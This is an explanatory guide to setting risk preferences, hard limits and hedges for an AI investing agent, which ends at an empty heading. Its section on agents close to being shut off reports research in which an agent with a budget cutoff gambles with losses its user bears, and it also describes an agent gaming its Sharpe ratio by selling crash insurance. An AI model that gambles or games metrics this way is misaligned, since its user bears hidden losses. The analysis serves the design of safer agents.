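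A γ below 1 makes no sense for someone who cares about long-run growth, because lowering it further adds risk and reduces growth. At a γ of 0.5, the formula would put 309% of the user's money in the fund, and growth above cash would be zero. Holt and Laury's subjects typically had a γ between 0.3 and 0.5, measured on small prizes, so an agent that used a γ in that range could ruin its user.

As Thorp notes, these figures assume that prices move without jumps, the investor adjusts the portfolio continuously, and there are no taxes or trading costs. They also assume that the return and volatility stay constant. Jumps affect the riskiest portfolio most. On 19 October 1987, the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell about 20.5%. A fall like that would cost Maria 32% of her money with a γ of 1, 16% with a γ of 2 and 8% with a γ of 4.

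The top row also assumes that Maria can borrow about $43,000 at the same 3% she earns on cash. If a broker charged her 5%, the fund's expected advantage on borrowed money would be only 3%, and borrowing would no longer be worthwhile, so her full Kelly share would be 100%.

### When the forecast is wrong

The formula treats the 5% return above cash as known. Nobody knows it. Even 50 years of returns from a fund with 18% volatility would leave a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points in its average return. Suppose the true figure is 2.5%, half of what the agent expects, and the agent keeps to the shares it has already worked out:

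| γ the agent uses | Share in the fund | Expected growth above cash | Actual growth above cash | Actual chance of ever being 25% behind cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154% | 3.9% | none | 100% |
| 2 | 77% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 75% |
| 4 | 39% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 42% |

An error that doubles the agent's bets turns half Kelly into full Kelly, and full Kelly into double Kelly, which adds a lot of risk but no long-run growth. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI trading systems, notes that most implementations use a fraction of Kelly because the full amount is so sensitive to such errors.

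That explanation is incomplete, because uncertainty alone gives a person who cares only about growth no reason to bet less. If the true return above cash were equally likely to be 2.5% or 7.5%, a γ of 1 would still give the highest growth on average, 3.9% against 2.9% for a γ of 2. Betting a fraction of Kelly makes sense only for someone who dislikes large losses, as Maria does, or who has reason to think that forecasts are too high more often than too low. Thorp offers several reasons to think they are. People find trading systems by searching past data, so some apparent successes are luck, and a system that does work attracts money until its advantage shrinks.

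An agent that picks its own trades also disproportionately picks ones it has overestimated, because it prefers the trades on which its estimates look best. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Forecasting* how much this can cost on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. They replayed 58 trades with an agent's archived forecasts. Staking $10 on each trade lost 10.7% of the money staked, while staking the same total in proportion to the agent's estimated advantage lost 55.5%.

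The forecasts were poor. Their Brier score, an error measure where lower is better, was 0.329, while answering "50%" every time would score 0.25. The agent bet more where it saw a larger advantage, which mostly meant betting more on its mistakes.

Wang and colleagues' own system, Raven-Agent, discards trades that fail liquidity, confidence and other checks, then stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount. If a contract costs 40 cents and the agent puts the chance of a payout at 50%, full Kelly is 17% of the account and Raven-Agent stakes about 4%. It made 15.9% on the 42 trades that passed, whereas flat $10 stakes on those trades lost 4.7%. With so few trades, this could easily be luck. They also did not test half or full Kelly, so the result is no evidence that a quarter is the right fraction.

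A larger test, *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), gave agents the Kelly objective directly. Language models bet through a simulated season of English Premier League football and were told to maximise the long-run growth of their money. The reward after each matchday was the change in the logarithm of the account balance, which amounts to a γ of 1. Every model lost money on average over five attempts. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%, and several models went broke in at least one attempt.

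The odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%, which made it hard to profit. But the rules required only one bet per matchday and allowed a stake of a penny, so a model that correctly estimated it had no advantage could have finished the season with almost all its starting money. A well-chosen γ does not protect a user from an agent that overestimates how good its forecasts are. The models tested were from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

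The formula is safer to use for Maria's share fund than for football bets. The fund's expected return above cash is a reward for bearing market risk, so she doesn't need to know more than other investors to earn it. For trades based on the agent's own opinion, the agent should lower its forecast of the return before applying the formula. Raising γ would reduce the stake too, but γ describes Maria's attitude to risk, and a higher value would also shrink her holding in the fund, which doesn't depend on the agent's opinions.

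### Other ways to state the preference

The closest alternative is a mean-variance weight, where the agent scores each portfolio by its expected return minus a weight times its variance. With a weight of ½γ, this is the score derived above, so the two approaches give nearly the same results for a diversified fund. The results differ when a gamble is large or lopsided, because variance penalizes surprisingly good results as well as bad ones.

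Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. Financial firms often use it alongside value at risk, the loss at which those worst cases begin. If half of Maria's money is in shares and yearly returns follow a bell curve, the worst 5% of years begin at a loss of about $7,400 and average a loss of about $10,500. If all of it is in shares, the average loss in the worst 5% of years is $23,300.

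Maria may find this easier to think about than γ because it is in dollars. She could tell the agent to seek the highest expected return while keeping the average loss in the worst 5% of years to $10,000. That would put 48% in shares, equivalent to a γ of 3.2, which is close to the 3.1 from the mix she chose. The result would depend heavily on what is assumed about the worst years, though, and a bell curve understates how bad they have been. Xia and colleagues point out that such measures also assume the pattern of returns will not change.

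The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility keeps the utility curve but adds a second function for how a person treats probabilities. The calculation starts with the worst outcome and adds each improvement on it, weighted by a function h of the chance of doing at least that well. For two outcomes:

value = u(worse) + h(chance of the better) × (u(better) − u(worse))

If h(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If h(p) = p², a 50% chance counts as only 25%, so the person gives possible improvements less weight than their probability. Someone who valued every dollar equally but had this h would rate Maria's coin toss at $60,000 + ¼ × $44,000 = $71,000 and decline it. The same function explains why Kate booked a table at the mediocre restaurant. She values a 50% chance of a dinner worth 2.2 at only 0.55, and the certain table at 1.

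These approaches lead to different decisions about the same gamble. Suppose Maria's agent finds an investment with a 10% chance of gaining $80,000 and a 90% chance of losing $2,000.

| How the agent states the preference | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Utility curve with γ = 2 | worth a sure $82,200, against the $80,000 she has | accept |
| Mean-variance with γ = 2 | expected return of 7.8% minus a penalty of 9.5% | decline |
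| Highest expected gain, with an average loss of at most $10,000 in the worst 5% of cases | average loss of $2,000 | accept |
| Risk-weighted, h(p) = p², every dollar equal | worth a sure $78,800 | decline |

The mean-variance answer is hard to defend. If the possible gain rose to $160,000, the score would drop from −1.7% to −19.2%, even though the gamble would be better in every respect. The risk-weighted answer at least reflects a feeling people have, that a 10% chance is too small to pay for. The agent would therefore learn more by presenting the gamble to Maria and asking why she accepts or declines it than by asking another question about coin tosses.

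Risk weighting causes trouble when an agent makes many small decisions. An agent with h(p) = p² would refuse an even chance of gaining $12 or losing $10, since −$10 + ¼ × $22 is a loss of $4.50. It would refuse this bet every time, even if offered it a thousand times, though accepting them all would almost certainly make money. To avoid this, the agent would have to judge its trades together rather than one by one. A person with $80,000 and a γ of 2 would accept each bet, because the utility curve is almost straight over such small amounts.

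### The dispute over the Allais choices

The best-known reason for adding something like h is Allais's pair of choices. Most people keep a certain $1 million when the alternative carries a 1% chance of nothing, yet prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. A few lines of algebra show why no single utility curve fits both preferences. With amounts in millions, the first one means:

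u(1) > 0.89 u(1) + 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides leaves 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0). The second preference means:

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1), which is the reverse. Changing γ cannot remove the contradiction, because it arises whatever the utilities are.

With h(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, both choices make sense. The certain million is worth 1, and the first gamble is worth 0.9901. In the other pair, the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.0121, and the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.02. An extra 1% risk of getting nothing matters much more when the alternative is certain than when failure is already likely.

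Defenders of expected utility have two replies. The first is that money doesn't fully describe the outcomes. Someone who turns down a certain million and ends up with nothing feels regret that someone who loses on a long shot does not, so the two outcomes deserve different utilities. As Clatterbuck and colleagues note, the same amount of money then has different utilities in different contexts. This makes the choices consistent with expected utility, but an agent could no longer predict Maria's choices from a single utility curve. It would have to learn how much each kind of disappointment lowers her utility.

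The other reply is that people who choose this way are making a mistake, and that an agent should not copy it. The usual argument is that they can make a plan and then reverse it. Imagine the first Allais choice in two stages. There is an 89% chance that the person receives $1 million. Otherwise, they choose between a certain $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Before the first stage, a person with h(p) = p² plans to take the certain million. If they reach the second stage, they value the gamble at 1.65 and the certain million at 1, so they gamble. An expected-utility maximiser never reverses a plan in this way.

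Defenders of Buchak's view can answer that a person should choose a whole plan and keep to it. Buchak argues, in a passage quoted by Clatterbuck and colleagues, that some people reasonably think a guarantee of something moderately valuable is a better way to get what they want than a mere chance of something very valuable. Clatterbuck and colleagues also describe a rival view, on which people like or dislike risk for its own sake. They advise against designing an agent to treat any one formal theory as the truth about its user.

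The dispute makes little practical difference for dividing savings between a share fund and cash. Maria can give her agent a γ of about 3, tell it that this applies to the $80,000 and not to her total wealth, and check the resulting portfolio against the average loss she would accept in a bad year. The theories differ on rare, large outcomes, so for those the agent should show her the possible results instead of relying on γ alone.

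## Setting hard limits and knowing what they cost

A γ of about 3 will keep the holdings Maria's agent chooses sensible only if its forecasts are roughly right and it applies the formula correctly. Hard limits matter most when either condition fails, because the agent can follow them without forecasting anything.

### The limits a user can set

| Limit | What it prevents | What it misses | Maria's setting |
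|---|---|---|---|
| Money handed over | Losses on savings outside the account, if the agent can't borrow | Loss of the whole account | $80,000, with no power to draw more |
| Reserved cash with a date | Having to sell shares in a slump to pay a known bill | Bills that come early | $20,000 for 18 months, in an account the agent can't reach |
| Permitted assets | Losses on products the user doesn't understand | Bad choices among permitted assets | The share fund, shares in large companies and cash; no options without her approval |
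| Position size | One oversized bet | Many small bets that fall together | At most $40,000 in shares of all kinds, or twice the amount by which the account exceeds $60,000 if that is less |
| Concentration | Ruin through one company's collapse | A fall in the whole market | $4,000 in any one company, $8,000 in individual companies altogether |
| Borrowing | Losses larger than the account, and forced sales | Borrowing inside a fund or other product | None, and no funds that borrow |
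| Daily loss | A malfunction that runs all day | Slow losses | No more purchases that day after a loss of $3,200 |
| Cumulative loss | Continued trading on a failing strategy | Falls too sudden to act on | No more purchases below $64,000 until Maria has reviewed the account |
| Drawdown | Giving back large gains | Whether the loss matters to the user | A message to Maria at 15% below the peak, but no forced sale |
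| Turnover | Trading costs that eat up the gains | A few large, bad trades | $60,000 of purchases a year |

The position limit does most to protect Maria's retirement. It is based on her capacity for loss, which assumes that shares might halve, and it adjusts as the value of her account changes. Suppose she starts with $40,000 in the fund and the fund falls 20%. Her account is then worth $72,000, which is $12,000 above her line, so the agent may hold only $24,000 in shares and has to sell $8,000 worth. If the fund climbs back to its old price, she ends with $78,000 instead of $80,000, so the rule costs her $2,000. If it keeps falling to half its original price, she ends with $63,000 instead of $60,000, so the rule saves her $3,000.

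Several of the other limits guard mainly against a faulty agent. With $40,000 in a broad fund, Maria would lose $3,200 in a day only if the market fell 8%, which is rare, so a loss of that size may well mean the agent has done something wrong. The turnover limit stops an agent that trades too much. If trading costs 0.1% of the amount traded, selling and rebuying $40,000 of shares every week would cost $4,160 a year, about twice what Maria expects to earn above cash. An agent's test results may not show this problem if they leave out trading costs. Xia and colleagues examined test results for 80 trading systems and found explicit transaction costs for only 47.

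Limits can also conflict. If the daily loss limit blocked all trades, the agent could not make the sales that the position limit requires after a fall. Maria's daily, cumulative and turnover limits therefore apply only to purchases.

### The price of a limit

A limit that changes what the agent does usually costs some expected gain. Researchers who train agents by trial and error often describe the trade-off as a constrained Markov decision process. The agent makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the choices it will have later, and has to solve this problem:

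maximise expected gain, subject to expected cost ≤ d

The cost can be anything the user wants to restrict, and d is the ceiling on it. A common way to solve the problem is to combine the two into one score:

score = expected gain − λ × (expected cost − d)

The multiplier λ (lambda) is the penalty for each unit of cost. The program raises λ while the expected cost is above the ceiling and lowers it, to zero if necessary, while the expected cost is below the ceiling. The final λ is the expected gain the user gives up by lowering the ceiling by one unit.

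For Maria, the cost could be her average loss in the worst 5% of years. A $10,000 ceiling on that loss allows her to hold 48% in the fund, for an expected gain of $1,930 a year above cash. A $9,000 ceiling allows 44%, for an expected gain of $1,774. Each $1,000 reduction in the ceiling therefore lowers her expected gain by about $156 a year, which makes λ about 0.16.

A limit has a cost only when it changes the agent's choice. Maria's preferred mix is half shares and half cash, so her $40,000 cap costs her nothing when she starts. A person with a γ of 2 would rather hold 77% in the fund, so the same cap is as bad for them as losing $190 a year for certain.

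A ceiling on expected cost is weaker than a hard limit because it restricts only the average. An agent with a ceiling of $1,000 on its expected yearly loss could take a 1% chance of losing all $80,000, since that adds only $800 to the average. If Maria wants to rule out such a loss, she needs a rule that applies to every trade, such as her cap on shares.

### What a drawdown limit costs

A user can limit either the chance of a large fall or the fall itself. Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016) studied the first kind of limit in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*. They looked for the bets that make money grow fastest in the long run with, say, less than a 10% chance of ever losing 30% of the starting amount. They call this loss a drawdown, although they measure it from the start, not the peak. The exact problem is hard to solve, so they replaced the limit with a slightly stricter one that a computer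 can handle.

For a fund whose price moves without jumps, their method amounts to taking Thorp's formula for the chance of falling behind cash and solving it for γ. If Maria will accept a 10% chance of ever falling 25% behind cash, γ is ½ + ½ × log 0.10 ÷ log 0.75, or 4.5, and she should hold 34% in the fund.

Grossman and Zhou (1993), in *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns*, studied an investor who never wants to lose more than a fixed percentage of the highest value reached so far. They showed that such an investor should hold risky assets in proportion to the surplus, the amount by which the account exceeds its floor. For the fastest long-run growth, the multiple is the full Kelly share, which is 1.54 for Maria's fund. With a 25% drawdown limit, the rule is:

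amount in the fund = 1.54 × (account − 75% of its peak)

At a peak of $80,000 she would hold $30,900 in the fund. If the account fell to $72,000, she would hold $18,500, and at $64,000 only $6,200.

Kardaras, Obłój and Platen (2012), in *The numéraire property and long-term growth optimality for drawdown-constrained investments*, proved a simple result about the cost. An investor who allows a drawdown of 25% can get at most 25% of the long-run growth above cash that would be possible without the limit. One who allows 10% can get at most 10% of it. The table compares these limits for Maria, counting falls relative to what cash would have earned:

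| Limit | Share in the fund | Best long-run growth above cash, per year |
|---|---|---|
| None (full Kelly) | 154% | 3.9% |
| At most a 20% chance of ever being 25% behind cash | 47% | 2.0% |
| At most a 10% chance of ever being 25% behind cash | 34% | 1.5% |
| Never more than 25% below the peak | 39% at the peak, less below it | 1.0% |
| Never more than 10% below the peak | 15% at the peak, less below it | 0.4% |

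Tightening the drawdown limit from 25% to 10% costs Maria about 0.6 percentage points of growth a year. Each percentage point of tightening costs about 0.04 percentage points of growth, or $31 a year on $80,000.

These results assume that the agent trades continuously and that prices don't jump. Klass and Nowicki (2005), in *The Grossman and Zhou investment strategy is not always optimal*, showed that the surplus rule no longer gives the best growth when trading isn't continuous. Maria's floor is less vulnerable, because she holds 1.54 times the surplus in the fund and only a sudden fall of more than 65% in the fund would take her below the floor.

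She still has little reason to accept this limit. If her account grew to $120,000, a 25% drawdown limit would put the floor at $90,000 and allow her only $46,000 in the fund, although her retirement is in doubt only if the account falls below $60,000. Her position limit uses the same surplus rule but keeps the floor at $60,000, so she asked only for a message about drawdowns.

How much growth a limit gives up also depends on the available bets. Busseti and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of betting with 19 risky bets to choose from. Full Kelly betting grew the money by 6.2% a round but lost more than 30% of the starting amount in about 40% of the runs. Their method cut that chance to 10% with growth of 4.7%, while scaling down the Kelly bets to the same risk gave about 3.5%. In a second example, closer to an investment portfolio, scaling down did as well as their method, but the same protection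 reduced growth more, from 7.7% to 4.3%.

Limiting drawdowns sacrifices even more growth when the risk is a rare, large loss. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) describes a bet with a 95% chance of gaining 15% of the stake and a 5% chance of losing 95% of it. Full Kelly stakes 67% of the gambler's money on each bet, and the expected maximum drawdown is about 90%. Capping the expected maximum drawdown at 20% reduces the stake to about 10% of the gambler's money and growth per bet from 4.0% to 0.9%.

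### Limits and targets that backfire

An agent can obey a limit and still leave its user worse off. Suppose Maria tells her agent to keep the chance of losing more than $20,000 below 5%, which is a value-at-risk limit. This would rule out a 6% chance of losing $21,000 but allow a 4% chance of losing all $80,000.

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out what a rational investor does under a value-at-risk limit. The investor insures against moderately bad markets and leaves the worst ones uninsured, up to exactly the probability the limit permits. The worst markets are the most expensive to insure against, and the limit treats a huge loss the same as one just over the threshold. To pay for protection in the moderately bad markets, the investor accepts larger losses in the worst ones than without the limit.

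In their calculations, those losses were only 1% to 10% larger than without a limit. But in many of their cases, losses in the worst markets were two to ten times larger under the value-at-risk limit than under a ceiling on expected loss, which counts the size of losses as well as their probability. While the outcome was still uncertain, the investor with the value-at-risk limit also sometimes held more in shares than one with no limit, hoping to finish above the line.

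A later paper, *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model*, found that the problem eases if prices can jump, because the investor then insures more of the worst cases. But an investor who underestimates the jumps fails to stay within the limit. Limits of this kind may also hurt everyone else. In the simulations of *Asset price dynamics with value-at-risk constrained traders*, markets had deeper and longer slumps when many traders managed risk this way. The same could happen if thousands of agents sold at similar thresholds, and Maria's position limit would add to the selling.

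Performance targets can do more harm than limits. The Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's return above cash divided by its volatility, and for Maria's fund it is 5 ÷ 18, or 0.28. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) derives rules for maximizing the ratio with options, without any skill at picking investments. Selling insurance against rare disasters is one way to produce an impressive record.

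Suppose an agent sells protection against a market crash. It earns $400 in 99 months out of 100 and loses $40,000 in the other, so on average it loses $4 a month. There is a 55% chance that five years pass without a crash. In that case, its recorded return would be 6% a year above cash, and if small monthly variations give it a volatility of 2%, its Sharpe ratio would be 3. Anyone choosing between agents by Sharpe ratio would prefer this one to the share fund by a wide margin.

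*Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (Goetzmann et al., 2007) describes a measure that resists such tricks. It resembles the average utility of the returns, calculated with the same kind of curve that γ describes. Averaged over many possible histories, the measure would rank the crash insurance below cash, but five lucky years would still score well. Maria's ban on options protects her better because it doesn't rely on the agent's record.

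Stop-loss orders backfire in a simpler way. A stop-loss order tells the broker to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. *Regulatory Notice 16-19* from FINRA, which regulates US brokers, explains that the order then becomes an instruction to sell at whatever the market pays, which can be far below the chosen price. If Maria put a stop 10% below the current price on her $40,000 holding, she might expect to lose at most $4,000. But if the fund opened 20% lower one morning, she would lose $8,000.

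A brief plunge can also trigger a stop just before the price recovers. FINRA notes that the New York Stock Exchange, Nasdaq and BATS stopped accepting such orders because of these risks, though brokers may still take them. A stop-limit order sets a minimum sale price, but InvestmentNews' *Stop-loss orders often don't work in volatile markets* points out that it doesn't guarantee a sale. After the same drop, Maria would avoid selling at the low price but would still own the falling fund.

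Her position limit is safer because it takes effect before prices fall. An agent that holds $40,000 in shares and no borrowed money can lose at most $40,000 in a sudden drop, even if it can't sell anything that day.

### Agents close to being shut off

Many users would want to switch an agent off once it has lost a certain amount. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies how such a rule changes an agent's best strategy. In the paper's model, an agent has a budget that grows with gains and shrinks with losses. If the budget reaches zero, the agent stops and earns nothing more, but any loss beyond the budget doesn't count against the agent.

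They illustrate this with two coins. The silver coin always pays $1, while the gold coin is equally likely to pay $10 or cost $10. For an agent with plenty of money, silver is better, since gold pays nothing on average. But an agent with $1 and one round left can lose only that dollar, so it values gold at half of $10 minus half of $1, or $4.50, and chooses it. A user who has to pay the other $9 after a loss would want it to choose silver.

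Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved three general results for an agent that only maximises its expected reward. With a large enough budget, it picks the action with the highest average reward. With a small budget and a long time left, it can become too cautious, because running out would forfeit all its later rewards. With a small budget and little time left, it gambles. These changes can happen without anyone giving the agent a preference for risk, and without the agent making a mistake.

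Five language models also played the coin game, each starting with $1. In a ten-round game, all five chose silver first, which was correct. In a three-round game, starting with gold leads to an expected $6.88 and starting with silver to $6.50. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, which reason at length before answering, chose gold when told to take as much time as they needed and silver when told to answer quickly. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which do not reason this way, chose silver.

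This is thin evidence about how agents behave with real money. Jarne Ornia and colleagues say they weren't aiming for statistically significant results, and much stronger models have since appeared. The researchers also told the models to maximise expected returns and that play would stop when the money ran out, so gold was the right answer. Even correct answers sometimes rested on faulty reasoning. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted the full $10 loss in the last round, although it had correctly capped that loss in the three-round game. The test shows that some models could work out when gambling pays, but not that they would gamble against a user's interests.

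The conflict with the user has two sources. First, the user pays for losses beyond the agent's budget. Suppose a company closes Maria's account if it falls to $60,000, and doesn't count losses below that level in the agent's score. On the last day, the account stands at $61,000 and the agent finds a trade with an even chance of gaining $10,000 or losing $12,000. Maria would lose $1,000 on average, but the agent's score would rise by $4,500 on average because it can fall by only $1,000. Second, Maria cares about her retirement, while an agent judged on this quarter's results may have only a few days left to recover a loss.

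In the model, a bigger penalty for bad outcomes doesn't work because the agent already ignores losses beyond its budget, so the designer has to reward safer outcomes instead. Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved that this can prevent a particular disaster if the agent has a safe action whose possible outcomes don't overlap with those of the dangerous one. Without such an action, they could give no general guarantee. The agent could also learn to pursue the extra rewards in unintended ways.

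Their second remedy is to have the agent plan further ahead, so that it puts more value on surviving. This takes more computation, and too long a horizon can make an agent with little money overcautious. The model is also simpler than a real account. It has one budget and a limited set of outcomes, and the agent knows all the probabilities.

Maria can avoid most of the problem by making the dangerous trade impossible. At $61,000, her position limit allows the agent only $2,000 in shares, and it can't borrow or use options without her approval, so it can lose at most $2,000. The company could also score the agent on all of Maria's losses, including those after it is switched off.

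## Instructing an agent to hedge

Maria's hard limits restrict what her agent may buy, while a hedge offsets losses on what she already owns. She pays for the hedge up front or by giving up some of the gain in a good market. Her agent can reduce many of her risks without options, so it should try those simpler methods first.

### Protection without options

The simplest method is to hold more cash, which takes one order and never expires. Moving $10,000 from the share fund to cash saves Maria $5,000 if shares halve and costs her $500 a year in expected gain. This technically reduces her exposure rather than hedging it, but any hedge should have to do better than this to be worth using.

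Money needed on a set date should be in an investment that matures by then. Maria needs $20,000 in 18 months, and a government bond or savings certificate that matures just before then would also fix her interest rate, which an ordinary cash account doesn't.

Diversification means holding assets that don't all fall together. If two funds each have a volatility of 18% and the correlation between them is 0.5, an even mix has a volatility of 15.6%. With a correlation of 0.9, the figure is 17.5%, so adding the second fund hardly reduces the risk. Correlations can also change at a bad time. *Buffer ETFs Offer Strategic Ways to Hedge* points to 2022, when shares and bonds both fell.

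Ordinary insurance covers losses unrelated to markets, but it can still affect how much Maria invests. If a policy covered her boiler, for example, she would not need to hold back $5,000 for a new one and could keep the full $40,000 in shares.

### Puts and collars

A put option gives its buyer the right to sell at an agreed price, called the strike, until the option expires. The buyer pays a premium for this right. A standard US share option covers 100 shares. Someone who owns shares and buys a put on them has a protective put, which makes up the difference if the share price falls below the strike.

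Suppose Maria's fund trades at $100 a share and her agent wants a one-year put with a strike of $90. The standard way to estimate its price is the Black–Scholes formula:

put = strike ÷ (1 + r) × N(−d₂) − share price × N(−d₁)

N(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. For one year, d₂ = [log(share price ÷ strike) + log(1 + r) − ½σ²] ÷ σ, and d₁ = d₂ + σ. With r at 3% and σ at 18%, d₂ is 0.66 and d₁ is 0.84, so:

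put = $87.38 × 0.2548 − $100 × 0.2006 = $2.20

Protecting her $40,000 holding would take four contracts and cost about $880. The price is very sensitive to expected volatility. If traders expected volatility of 22% instead of 18%, the put would cost $3.38 per share.

A call option is the right to buy at a fixed price. In a collar, a shareholder buys a put and sells a call, using the money from the call to pay for the put. By the same formula, selling a call with a strike of $120 would bring in $2.14, nearly the cost of Maria's put. In exchange, she would give up any gain above 20%.

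### Maria's outcomes

These are the year-end values of Maria's $80,000, including interest, if she starts with $40,000 in the fund and the agent doesn't trade during the year. The last column replaces the hedge with a smaller share holding that has about the same average result as the put.

| Change in the fund | No hedge | Put | Collar | $34,000 in shares, no hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40% | $65,200 | $76,300 | $77,200 | $67,800 |
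| −20% | $73,200 | $76,300 | $77,200 | $74,600 |
| −5% | $79,200 | $78,300 | $79,200 | $79,700 |
| +20% | $89,200 | $88,300 | $89,200 | $88,200 |
| +30% | $93,200 | $92,300 | $89,200 | $91,600 |
| Average | $84,400 | $84,100 | $83,900 | $84,100 |

The put costs Maria about $900 in every year when the fund doesn't fall by more than 10%, and saves her $11,100 after a 40% fall. On average she loses about $300 a year by buying it. The collar costs almost nothing up front but about $500 a year on average, because she gives up large gains, which are common. *Defined Outcome ETFs* (Evens and Tran, 2026), a guide from the research firm Morningstar, found that the S&P 500 rose by more than 20% in nearly a third of 12-month periods since 1970. An agent that told her the collar was free would mislead her.

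Whether the put or the smaller holding leaves her better off depends partly on the put's price. At $3.38 per share, the put would cost her about $800 a year on average, and she could give up the same amount by holding only $24,000 in shares. After a 20% fall, the smaller holding would then leave her with $76,900 and the put with $75,800. After a 40% fall, the put would leave her with more, $75,800 compared with $72,100.

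### Bought protection or fewer shares

The table shows the put at its best, because the fall begins when Maria buys it and ends when it expires. Roni Israelov's *Pathetic Protection* (2019), published by the fund manager AQR, compares portfolios protected with puts against mixes of shares and cash that earned the same return. It uses simulations and an index that tracks S&P 500 shares with puts 5% below the market. The puts reduced drawdowns effectively only if they carried no extra charge for volatility and the market fell over exactly the life of the option. In one comparison reported by the investment firm Alpha Architect, holding fewer shares gave the smaller drawdown 97% of the time over very short periods and 100% of the time over longer ones.

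One reason, Wiggins (2019) explains in a digest of the paper, is that the put may pay nothing if the market rises far above the strike and then crashes. Suppose Maria's fund climbs from $100 to $125 and then drops to $94. Her drawdown is 25%, but her $90 put pays nothing. The protected portfolios also held far more in shares than the mixes that matched their returns. Puts did best in sudden crashes and worst in long declines.

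The other reason is that sellers of puts have usually charged for more volatility than later occurred. *Still Not Cheap* (Jackson, 2015) summarises research that found this even in calm markets, when puts look cheap. But *The Decline of the Variance Risk Premium* (Dew-Becker and Giglio, 2025) finds that the overcharge on US index options has largely disappeared since about 2010, and attributes this to lower trading frictions and to dealers carrying less of the risk. This weakens the case against puts. Even a fairly priced put loses money on average, though, as Maria's does, because it removes some of the risk that shareholders earn a return for bearing.

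The best-known defenders of puts are Nassim Taleb and Mark Spitznagel, whose firm Universa sells protection against crashes. They argue that critics should judge the whole portfolio, because an investor with insurance can safely hold more shares. *Those Wonderful Tenbaggers* (Spitznagel, 2017) describes a hypothetical portfolio that puts 3% each year into insurance that returns ten times the stake if the S&P 500 falls by more than 15%, and otherwise pays nothing. The insurance alone earns nothing on average, but the portfolio would have grown faster than the S&P 500 because avoiding large losses leaves more money to compound. This held in every period Spitznagel tested only if the payoff was at least about eight times the stake, and he warned that naive imitators would probably fall short.

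In Advisor Perspectives' *Empirical Support for Tail Risk Strategies* (2020), the economist Michael Edesess used historical option prices to test a version that spent 3.33% of the portfolio each January on two-year puts with strike prices about 60% below the market. From 2006 to May 2020 it returned 9.4% a year, against 8.2% for shares alone and 7.0% for a mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds. Through the end of 2019, however, it returned 8.9% a year against 9.1% for shares alone, so its lead over shares came entirely from the 2020 crash. Edesess also picked this put partly because its 2020 gain resembled Universa's, and he cautioned that such options trade thinly.

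Maria's numbers support the defenders over a single year. If she put about $78,300 in the fund and spent $1,700 on puts at $2.20, she would end the year with at least $70,400, and her average result would be $85,700, better than with half shares and half cash. But she would have to buy new puts each year, and after a fall their strike would be based on the lower price. US shares returned about −9%, −12% and −22% in 2000, 2001 and 2002. With puts at the same price every year, she would have finished with about $55,000, below her $60,000 line. With half shares and half cash, she would have finished with $68,700, assuming no rebalancing and a 3% return on the cash.

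Funds that package options for ordinary investors have a poor record. AQR's *Buffer Madness* compared 102 options-based funds with mixes of shares and cash that had the same average exposure to the market. Between January 2020 and April 2025, 86% of the funds returned less than the matching mix, and 70% also had a worse drawdown. AQR has an interest here because it uses trend-following (buying what has been rising and selling what has been falling), which it favored over puts in *Tail Risk Hedging* (2020).

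Evens and Tran are more favourable to buffer funds, the most common type. They found that these funds charge an average of 0.75% a year and deliver the promised protection to people who hold them for the whole stated period, but suit few long-term investors. InvestmentNews reports that an index of the strategy lost about 8% in 2022, when the S&P 500 lost 19%, then missed 16 percentage points of gains over the next two years.

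A buffer fund would also cover the wrong losses for Maria, who can live with a 15% fall but not with a very deep one. A typical buffer fund absorbs the first 15% of a fall and leaves the rest to the investor. After a 40% fall, $40,000 in such a fund would lose $10,000, more than twice what it would lose with her put.

Maria's position limit already keeps her at $60,000 if shares halve, so she doesn't need a put to protect her retirement. If she wants a higher floor, her agent should first offer her a smaller share holding. A put makes more sense over a short period with a known end, for a holding she can't sell or doesn't want to sell for tax reasons.

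### When the hedge and the exposure come apart

Basis risk is the risk that a hedge and the thing it protects move differently. Suppose Maria's agent protected her $40,000 holding in a technology fund by buying puts on a broad index, with a strike 10% below the index's current level. If the fund fell 30% while the index fell only 8%, she would lose $12,000 on the fund and the puts would pay nothing at expiry. Puts on the fund itself avoid this problem, if they exist and enough people trade them.

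The amounts can differ as well. Four contracts match Maria's $40,000 holding exactly if the fund trades at $100, but at $600 a single contract would cover $60,000 of shares, and the extra $20,000 would be a bet that the fund will fall.

Dates cause a third mismatch. AQR's *There Ain’t No Such Thing as a Free Lunch* notes that returns on buffer funds can differ widely from their payoff diagrams except on the exact dates when the options begin and end. Maria's floor of $76,300 also applies only on the expiry date. After that she has no protection until the agent buys a new put, which may be much more expensive by then. If expected volatility rose to 30% after a crash, a put with a strike price 10% below the market would cost about $6 per $100 of shares, nearly three times as much as before.

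### Keeping a position in one piece

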